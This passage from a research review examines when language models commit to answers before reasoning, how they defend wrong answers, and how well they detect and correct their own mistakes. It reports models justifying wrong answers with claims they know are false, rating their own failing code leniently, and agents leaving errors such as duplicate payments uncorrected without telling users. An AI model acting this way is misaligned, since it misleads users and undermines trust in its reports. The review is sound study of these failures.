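Diffusion doesn't always prevent the problem. The third model, Dream, is a diffusion model that its developers built from a left-to-right one, and it lost up to 46%. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that diffusion models can also finalize an answer before finishing the reasoning that appears above it. Delaying the answer improved accuracy on all three models it tested, so the timing of the answer matters, regardless of where it appears on the page.

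Studies can underestimate how much accuracy larger models lose by answering before they reason. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies only ask for an answer without working, and that models often write out the working anyway. The team compared this with forced answers, for which they wrote the opening of the reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate of their 36 models on mathematics. On 398 competition problems, step-by-step reasoning raised its score by 16.0 points over its forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to be direct. It had written long replies to 79% of the problems when asked to be direct, so the 2.7-point gain understates how much it benefits from reasoning first.

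The harm from writing an answer in a single draft also varies with the task and the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models grade other models' answers without explaining their verdicts. On the harder cases, weaker graders often became less consistent, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly.

### Defending the first answer

A wrong verdict can also lead a model to make false statements that it would not otherwise have made. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* with 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number is prime, a third whether a given US state ever had a senator who had attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and the version of ChatGPT they tested did so 98%.

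When the models were wrong, they always went on to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. The team then asked each model about its false claims on their own, in a new conversation. GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%, so most of these claims did not come from missing knowledge. The team used the term "snowballing" for justifying a wrong answer with claims that the model can separately recognise as false.

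GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the original questions correctly, but this score is weak evidence of its ability. Every question within a set had the same correct answer, so a habit of starting with the opposite answer was enough to push the score well below the 50% expected from guessing. The follow-up questions printed in the paper all have the answer "no", which may also have made the models look better at spotting their errors. Still, the models wrote claims that they rejected when shown those claims alone, and that finding doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

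A model may defend its earlier answer simply because the text is in its context, not because it is attached to the answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) put a model's earlier reasoning and answer back into the prompt, either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution. Under either label, this made a correct first answer harder to overturn with bad advice. It also made a wrong first answer harder to correct with good advice.

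### Strict formats and word limits

Companies often need replies that other software can read, so they ask for a format such as JSON, which divides a reply into named fields. They can also enforce the format. At each step, the software discards every token that would break the rules and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$p'(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\mathbf{1}[x_t\text{ is valid}]$$

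Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. If the first field is called "answer" and must contain a number, the model can't begin with "Let me work this out", however likely that opening would otherwise be.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute over whether formats harm reasoning. It found that strict formats reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could help with classification. In one of the tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so some of the loss came from answering first. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes software for enforcing formats. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), an independent review of the dispute, agreed with .txt that poor prompts and unfair comparisons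 explained most of the result for Llama 3 8B, but still concluded that formats can do harm.

Newer studies disagree about where the harm comes from. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic in four formats, with and without enforcement. Accuracy changed significantly in 76 of the 144 combinations and fell in 72 of those. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and only 1.2 for Qwen3-8B. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that enforcement improves accuracy if the prompt asks for exactly the format that the software enforces.

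These results are probably compatible. Enforcing a format does little harm if it only removes formatting errors from a reply that would otherwise have followed the format, but it does a lot of harm if it blocks what the model was about to write, especially its reasoning steps.

The effect of a required format on Claude Haiku 4.5 varied greatly with the details of the test. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the model did slightly better with a required format than without one. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports that requiring JSON cut its score on hard competition problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's instructions were 1,774 characters long and made the model restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step within the JSON. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. When it could reason in prose first and then convert the result to JSON, it scored 82%.

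Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's spare capacity. That fits GPT-4o-mini, which lost 28 points even when allowed four times as many tokens. But it is hard to predict which models have spare capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost no points when answering in JSON, although it scored 89.3% in free prose, almost the same as Haiku.

The largest drop in accuracy, from 60% to 10%, came when Fan required GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a software tool. Accuracy fell because the model sent the tool its inputs without writing any reasoning first. Of all the format effects, this one looks most like the result of simply answering before reasoning.

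A word limit can change a model's verdict only if it cuts reasoning the model would have written before the verdict. Requests for brevity also shorten large models' replies more than small models'. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) asked for a letter and a single sentence of explanation on multiple-choice questions. This shortened large models' typical replies by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but small models' replies by only 15%. When large and small models are compared under the same word limit, the large ones may therefore lose much more of their reasoning.

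### Does next-token training teach poor planning?

A model with a plan could give the right verdict before writing the reasons. Critics of left-to-right models often argue that errors must accumulate even with a plan, but their argument assumes that every error ruins the answer and that the model never corrects one. Under those assumptions, even a 0.1% chance of error at each token would leave a 600-token answer only a 55% chance of being right.

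In 2024, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan made the subtler argument that training on next tokens could prevent a model from learning to plan in the first place, and they devised a simple puzzle to show it. The puzzle can be pictured as a town with $d$ roads leading out of it, each running through a series of villages without branching. The model gets the full list of connections and the name of the last village on one of the roads, and has to write out the route from the town to that village.

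Only the first village on the route is difficult, because the model has to trace the road back from the destination to find out which one to take. During training, the model always sees the correct route so far, so it can predict every later village by looking up which one comes next. It quickly learns to do that, and predicting those villages then no longer helps it learn to trace roads backwards. The models did not learn the whole backward search from predicting the first village alone, so they chose a road at random and were right about $1/d$ of the time. Models that learned to write the route in reverse had no trouble, because every step was then a lookup.

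This convincingly proves that the failure can happen. It is less clear how often it happens in ordinary text, because all of the puzzle's difficulty is in the first step.

There is also good evidence that ordinary training teaches some planning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a model's internal state at one token can contain enough information to predict several later tokens, and that Claude chooses rhyme words before it finishes a line of verse. In the rhyme experiment (Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku was about to end a line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word inside the model, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

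Next-token training rewards this kind of planning because a poet's choice of rhyme affects the words before it, so anticipating the rhyme makes those words easier to predict. That a model can choose a line's last word in advance doesn't show that it can know the result of a calculation before working through it. But it might also choose a conclusion before writing the reasoning.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

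Several studies from 2026 looked for such early conclusions. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the models' internal numbers just before the reasoning began and averaged them separately for questions that ended in "yes" and in "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

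$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

They then scored new questions by how closely the model's numbers pointed along $w$. They judged the scores by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5. On most tasks the AUC was above 0.9, so one could usually tell the answer from the score before the model had written any reasoning. On logic problems, where reasoning helped most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

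Even when an answer is predictable, the model might have given a different one if its reasoning had gone differently. To test this, the team pushed the models' internal numbers along $w$ while the models were writing. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning sometimes included made-up facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, the push continued while the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect may have come from changing those last words directly. The method rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

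Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with small reasoning models that had to decide whether to use a software tool. Their probes predicted the decision very reliably before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, and pushing the model's internal numbers reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

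Larger reasoning models settle on an answer early for some questions but not for others. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also asked another model whether it could tell the eventual answer from the reasoning so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the interrupted models usually gave their eventual answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved about as fast as its written reasoning did, so the reasoning was helping it reach the answer.

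Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence that most raised a model's confidence in its answer. Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The team left out problems that the models could solve without reasoning, so these figures don't show how often an answer is settled before the reasoning begins. To test whether the text after that sentence still mattered, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the sentence, the answer stayed the same 61% of the time, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. But when they changed half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same only 72% of the time, so their conclusion that the later steps have little or no influence is too strong.

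The car-wash question shows how an early conclusion can lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times, and 95% of the recommendations were to walk. Reasoning first barely helped, though nine of the ten correct recommendations, to drive, came when the model did so. A tool for reading the model's internal state returned "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the model then recommended driving. This suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it. However, the evidence comes from only one small model and one question, and the tool's results varied greatly with how Jo worded the query to it.

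Jo's first results had suggested the opposite, that reasoning helped quite a lot. But a limit of 1,024 tokens turned out to have cut off 31 replies mid-reasoning, before they reached a recommendation to walk.

### What reasoning first repairs

Reasoning first helps most when the model can reach the answer by calculating or checking. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the 2023 questions let both models answer all the senator questions correctly and reduced error rates to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights. It did not stop one error from leading to others, because a false step in the reasoning can mislead later steps just as a wrong answer given at the start can. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained claims that it rejected when asked about them separately.

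Reasoning before answering also gives some protection against misleading suggestions, but mainly where the model can derive the answer itself. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) had users suggest a wrong answer to questions that the model could otherwise get right. When it reasoned first, the fully trained version of Tulu, an open-weight model, accepted the wrong answer on 1% of arithmetic questions, down from 90%. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96% to 65%. A calculation gives the model evidence that doesn't depend on the user's suggestion. If the question is about a fact, there is often nothing to work out, and the model may just use its reasoning to justify what the user said.

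The effect of irrelevant details in the question may be just as hard to remove. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 49% to 56%, but adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by about 12 points whether or not the prompt asked for an explanation. This is only indirect evidence on whether explaining before answering helps, since many models explained themselves unasked and the explanation may not have come before the answer.

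A model that reasoned first would very likely give the woman with a train to catch the right answer, because her question contains all the times and asks for the result. A model that reasoned first about the itinerary might still write notes only about restaurants and museums, and never compare the passport's expiry date with the entry rule.

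## Noticing errors in its own text

A false sentence early in a reply doesn't have to ruin the rest, because a model can write "actually, that's wrong" at any later point. To recover, it has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and correct it. Suppose the reply to the man with the expiring passport opens with "your passport covers the whole trip". When the model reaches the entry rules, it might detect a contradiction, trace it to the opening sentence and work out that he has to renew the passport before he leaves. It might instead detect nothing, pick the wrong sentence, or find the false sentence but replace it with another mistake.

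### When checking is easier than answering

Checking is easier than answering when there is a shorter, separate way to test the result. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8633 takes many attempts, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. In sudoku, finding the next digit may take a search, while checking it for conflicts only requires looking at its row, column and box.

There is no such shortcut for many mistakes. The usual way to check a sum is to add the numbers again. A model that has stored the wrong date for a treaty will probably recall the same wrong date when it checks. Likewise, a model that never learned the six-month rule will approve the sentence about the passport for the same reason it wrote it.

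Suppose a share $e$ of answers start out wrong, and checking misses a share $m$ of those. Even if the model corrects everything it catches and spoils nothing, the share still wrong afterwards is

$$e\times m$$

What matters here is how often the model misses its own mistakes, which can be much more often than it misses other people's.

Models trained to notice planted mistakes can still miss most natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudokus. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted mistakes, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The Qwen model then recognised 94% of planted sudoku mistakes, but only 8% of those that the same base model made naturally after training on error-free solutions. For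 Gemma on multiplication, the rate fell from 83% to 20%. If 10% of answers start out wrong and every recognised mistake is corrected, Qwen's sudoku rates would leave 0.6% of answers wrong for planted mistakes and 9.2% for natural ones.

The planted mistakes were fairly realistic. For multiplication, the software that generated them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural mistakes exactly. But a natural mistake occurs where the model assigns a high probability to the wrong number, and that probability is still high when the model rechecks its work. Qwen recognised 78% of the natural multiplication mistakes but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake. These are tiny models, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger ones. The sudoku result does show that easy checking isn't enough by itself.

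### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters whose text a mistake is in. He placed the same mistake either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message, and let the model continue. He used three sets of mistakes:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, for example that 1 + 1 is 3;
- 1,313 school maths problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had planted in the reasoning;
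- 448 harder maths problems, with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had actually produced.

Neither condition included an instruction to check anything. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{corrects a mistake in its own reply})}{P(\text{corrects the same mistake in the user's message})}$$

It is 0 if the position makes no difference and 1 if the model corrects only the user's mistakes. Across 14 open models with no reasoning mode, or with it switched off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui then added the single word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's reply. The models' average rates of reaching the right answer were:

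| Mistakes | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, planted | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, real wrong solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% in relative terms, from 64.5% to about 7%. The 7% average includes some models whose blind spot became negative. On the harder maths, the blind spot was still about 19%, calculated from the averages in the table.

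Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the trivial mistakes in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning off, corrected one of the 286 mistakes.

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, left out closed models because Tsui needed to write the opening of the model's reply himself. A later version keeps the 64.5% and 89.3% figures and adds two Claude models:

| Blind spot | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
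|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 15.7% | 57.2% |
| School maths | 62.9% | 32.8% |
| Harder maths | 78.9% | 34.4% |

Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of trivial mistakes when they were in the user's message but only 42.7% when they were in its own reply. Both models' averages, 52% and 41%, are below the open models' average. However, two models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about closed models in general, let alone those of late 2026.

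Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time with reasoning off, 84% with reasoning on, and 88% with reasoning off and "Wait" added.

### A failure to start checking

"Wait" contains no information about the problem, so if adding it is enough to get the right answer, the model already had the necessary knowledge and hadn't used it. Tsui suggests that models rarely interrupt their own answers because their training data contains few examples of this. In collections of model answers written for ordinary chat training, only 5–10% of the examples contain a phrase like "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the typical example contains 30 such phrases in one collection and 170 in the other.

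Two results added in the later version support this. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 93% of mistakes in the user's message but 13% of those in its own reply. A version of the model trained on solutions that included mistakes and corrections corrected 97% and 95%, respectively. Tsui also found a direction in smaller models' internal activations that separates the user's text from the model's own. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activations along that direction raised its correction rate on school maths from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

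Part of the gap may come from the set-up. A user's message calls for a reply, but a model can end its own reply if it already looks finished. Several models often did this, and Tsui counted these empty continuations as failures. The models did fail to start checking, but we can't tell whether they would have missed the mistake if they had checked. Every test also contained a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

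The more serious limit is that most of these mistakes were not the tested model's own. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made naturally and put them in the user's message, where planted mistakes had been easy to correct. The models corrected only 4–11% of the natural ones. So for most of the natural mistakes, the model could not have produced the right answer no matter who had written the wrong one, and a reminder to check would probably have helped little.

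Natural mistakes on problems that a model solves only some of the time are a fairer test. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, collected 2,017 such mistakes from four open models without reasoning training. The models had to state their confidence after every step. Their stated confidence averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step, about the same as at correct steps. Theron then changed the stated confidence at that step to 10% and let the model continue. This raised the rate of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a stated confidence of 95%.

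That result supports Tsui's inference for natural mistakes too, though the effect is much smaller than for planted ones. The same doubt did harm when Theron inserted it after correct steps, where it lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points. Let $g$ be the gain from doubting a wrong step and $c$ the cost of doubting a right one. Inserting doubt helps overall only if the share of doubted steps that are really wrong is greater than

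$$\frac{c}{g+c}$$

If doubting a wrong step helps about as much as doubting a correct one hurts, doubt improves the result only when more than half of the doubted steps are wrong. So although a word like "Wait" can start a check, something still has to decide when to insert it.

A model that does check its own work may also be too lenient, as people often are with their own arguments. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. When the code appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.89 when models wrote and rated the code in the same reply, and to 0.92 when they rated it in their next reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing code.

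Telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect; the code's position in the conversation mattered much more. The leniency was strongest for code the model had just written and weaker for someone else's code placed in its reply, so tests with planted text may underestimate it. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency, even though reasoning models showed almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Those tests measured whether a model corrects a mistake as it continues, while Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work.

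### The spectral theory

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claimed to derive the blind spot mathematically. They treat a mistake as a small disturbance in the model's internal numbers and multiply together the effects that carry it from one token to the next. The product has a spectral radius $\rho$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which determines whether a disturbance eventually grows or dies away if the process repeats. They claim that a blind spot exists exactly when $\rho\ge 1$, and that a word like "Wait" overcomes it exactly when its strength $\kappa$ exceeds

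$$\kappa^*=\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

But when $\rho\ge 1$, this threshold is zero or negative, so any word with a positive strength would work. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous in that range, which is the only range where their theory predicts a blind spot to overcome. They explain Tsui's result by setting $\rho$ to 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof is also wrong, because they derive $\kappa<\kappa^*$ and then assert the opposite.

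I would expect trouble even with the algebra repaired.

A disturbance that dies away leaves the model as if the mistake had never happened. This doesn't correct the mistake, and the wrong sentence is still in the text, where the model can attend to it. A mistake in the user's message passes through the same layers, and the theory doesn't convincingly explain why it should be treated differently from the model's own.

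The experiments provide little evidence for this. In the main table, the average blind spot for four models before any correction is 64.5%, but their individual figures of 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4% average 35.7%. The 64.5% is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models. Tsui's training-data explanation is simpler and better supported.

### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection, location and correction separately on natural mistakes. Three models solved 500 of the more complex problems from a set of school maths questions, which Li calls GSM8K-Complex. They made 346 mistakes between them:

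| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Called wrong when asked | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Corrected when asked to check | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Corrected after the model guessed the location | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

Claude corrected almost three times as many mistakes as it detected. A model can correct a mistake without identifying it by working through the problem again and reaching the right answer. The detection scores are hard to interpret because Li reports them only for wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may simply have been more willing than Claude to call a solution wrong.

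Li's main finding is that the strongest model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its mistakes. Li suggests this is because stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. GPT-3.5 mostly made calculation errors, which a second look can fix, while DeepSeek more often misread the problem or chose the wrong approach. This explanation is plausible, since a model that solves 94% of the problems will fail mostly on hard ones.

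The evidence for it is weak, though. Three more corrections would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. The models classified their own mistakes, so a model that misunderstood a problem may also have misclassified the mistake. The percentages for DeepSeek's mistake types (44, 33 and 22) can't come from all 30 of its wrong answers, so the breakdown must leave some out.

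DeepSeek improved from 5 corrections to 8 when given hints about the location of the mistake, although Li also writes that the hints hurt all three models. The hints were the models' own guesses, and a wrong guess can direct a model to a correct step. Theron cites earlier work in which models couldn't find their reasoning mistakes but could correct them when told the true location. Both results make sense if locating the mistake is often the hard part.

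### Signs of error inside the model

A model's internal activations can contain information about a mistake that its text doesn't show. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites several such findings, including that a probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's activations while the model is writing a wrong one.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an AUC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. After only the first step of the solution, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for one that read the text of that step.

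"Awareness" is probably too strong a word. After one step, many of the mistakes haven't happened yet, so the classifier may be recognising hard problems. To check, the team compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problem. The wrong ones scored clearly higher in three of four ordinary models, each tested on 13 to 24 problems. The difference disappeared in the one reasoning model tested, though that comparison had only 14 problems.

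The signal was also of little practical use. When the team used it to choose among 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, the chosen answer was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer.

For reasoning models, much of this information may be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on. A classifier that read the model's hidden states reached an AUC of 0.81, while one that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

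The team also tried to find the step at which each failed attempt became hopeless, by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and recording how often it still reached the right answer. Some attempts had a reasonable chance of success until a particular step and almost none afterwards. At the larger size, the classifier rated 81% of these attempts as more likely right than wrong. No single classifier located the fatal step better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the length of the reasoning. The internal numbers therefore help somewhat to detect errors but, with these methods, not to locate them.

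In more than half of the failed attempts, the model had no reasonable chance of success from any point tested. The problems were hard, so this share would be smaller in everyday use, but the result again suggests that many natural mistakes don't come from a failure to check.

### Reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models recover from their mistakes more often than ordinary models do, but not on every kind of task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) looked at attempts that contained at least one detectable failure. On tasks where step-by-step calculation helps, reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On a test of logical reading comprehension, the ordinary models recovered more often.

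A model can notice errors less often than another model but try to correct them more often. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models software tools that sometimes malfunctioned, and compared each reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models noticed the fault less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. They were no better at recovering. Because these faults came from the tools, the result is only indirect evidence of how models treat their own mistakes.

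In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) recover from mistakes. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made naturally, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line, and had 12 models continue from just after each one. The models received no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the mistake, or a plan for repairing it. The three kinds of help correspond closely to detection, location and correction.

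The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a plan. Full recovery is a demanding standard because the agent had to undo the damage, finish the task and, where there was a user, tell them about the mistake. In 15 of the 129 cases, the damage provably could not be undone, and in another 57 nobody knew whether it could be. Most runs also continued from another model's mistake.

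In one group of tasks, the team showed that 19 of the mistakes could be fixed, which gave 228 runs for each kind of help. Telling the agents that there was a mistake, or even where it was, changed almost nothing. Giving them a repair plan raised corrections from 10 to 70. Detection seemed to be the main obstacle in Theron's maths problems, but here most agents didn't know how to undo the mistake. The difference makes sense, because a model can replace a wrong line of algebra by writing a new one, while an agent that has changed a record needs to know what the record contained before and which actions will restore it.

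An agent can also finish its task without correcting the mistake. In tests with simulated everyday apps, agents left the original mistake, sometimes a duplicate payment, in place in 40 of 84 successful runs.

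## What longer thinking, revision and outside checks add

Asking a model to review its answer can make the answer worse. A model that corrects some of its mistakes will usually also make some correct answers wrong, and which effect is larger depends partly on how good the first answers were.

### The arithmetic of revision

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy after revision is

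$$a'=a(1-b)+(1-a)c$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right. When it revises, it fixes 30% of its wrong answers but changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it fixes 30 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. A model with the same two rates that starts at 60% would fix 120 answers and spoil 30, so its accuracy would rise to 69%.

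Revision helps only when

$$\frac{c}{b}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For revision to raise accuracy, a model that is right 50% of the time must be more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. At 90% accuracy it must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. As models improve, they therefore need to become much better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones to avoid losing accuracy when they revise.

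Repeated revision doesn't avoid this. If the rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach $c/(b+c)$, about 86% for the invented model, whatever the starting accuracy. In practice the rates change, because a model tends to fix the easy mistakes first.

### Gains that relied on the answer key

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from having a model criticise and redo its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of those gains to information that a model would not normally have. The earlier experiments had compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising as soon as it was right. Right answers were therefore never changed to wrong ones, so $b$ was zero and accuracy could not fall. On multiple-choice questions, telling the model to try again also rules out the option it has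 just chosen.

Huang's team ran the procedure with and without the key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in front of it, for at most two rounds:

| Percentage right | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
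| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its drop in accuracy on school maths amounts to a net loss of 13 correct answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy probably fell so sharply on commonsense questions because the wrong options often look relevant. A request to look for problems was enough to make the model switch from the right option to one of these. The team also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none produced revised answers that were more accurate than the first ones.

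Revision also requires extra runs of the model, which could be used for fresh attempts instead. On school maths problems, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. When three copies debated for two rounds, which takes nine responses, they got 83.0% right. The most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time.

Another reported gain from revision came from a difference between the prompts. On a writing task with constraints, revision had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the request to revise explained the task better than the original request. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the original request, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

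These models are three years old, so how often they fixed or spoiled answers is weak evidence about current models. The objections about answer keys, costs and prompts apply to any later study.

### Few mistakes left to fix

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*. For their benchmark, CorrectBench, they tried many revision methods on roughly 100 questions from each of seven tests. One method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer, raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 80.0% to 81.1% on commonsense questions.

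The team also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed and spoiled answers with a method called CoVe, in which the model writes itself questions about its answer and then answers them. The last column applies the revision formula to these figures:

| Test | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 51.1% |
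| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA (chains of facts) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.5% |

Claude fixed its mistakes at the highest rate on HotpotQA, but it should gain almost nothing there because few of its answers were wrong to begin with. Many of its GPQA answers were wrong, so fixing them at a lower rate still produces a gain of nearly 19 points.

The GPQA result is somewhat suspect because the average first score was below 25%, which is what guessing would give on the usual four-option questions. Something other than difficulty must have lowered the scores, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the way the team extracted the answers. Revision may have partly corrected for this, which would be the problem Huang and colleagues had found with prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not correct it, though, since the average with that instruction was 16.5%.

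Extra revision barely changed DeepSeek-V3's scores on most tests. Tie and colleagues count it as a reasoning model because its developers had trained it on a reasoning model's output, and they suggest that it had already corrected what it could while writing its first answer.

### Which tasks gain

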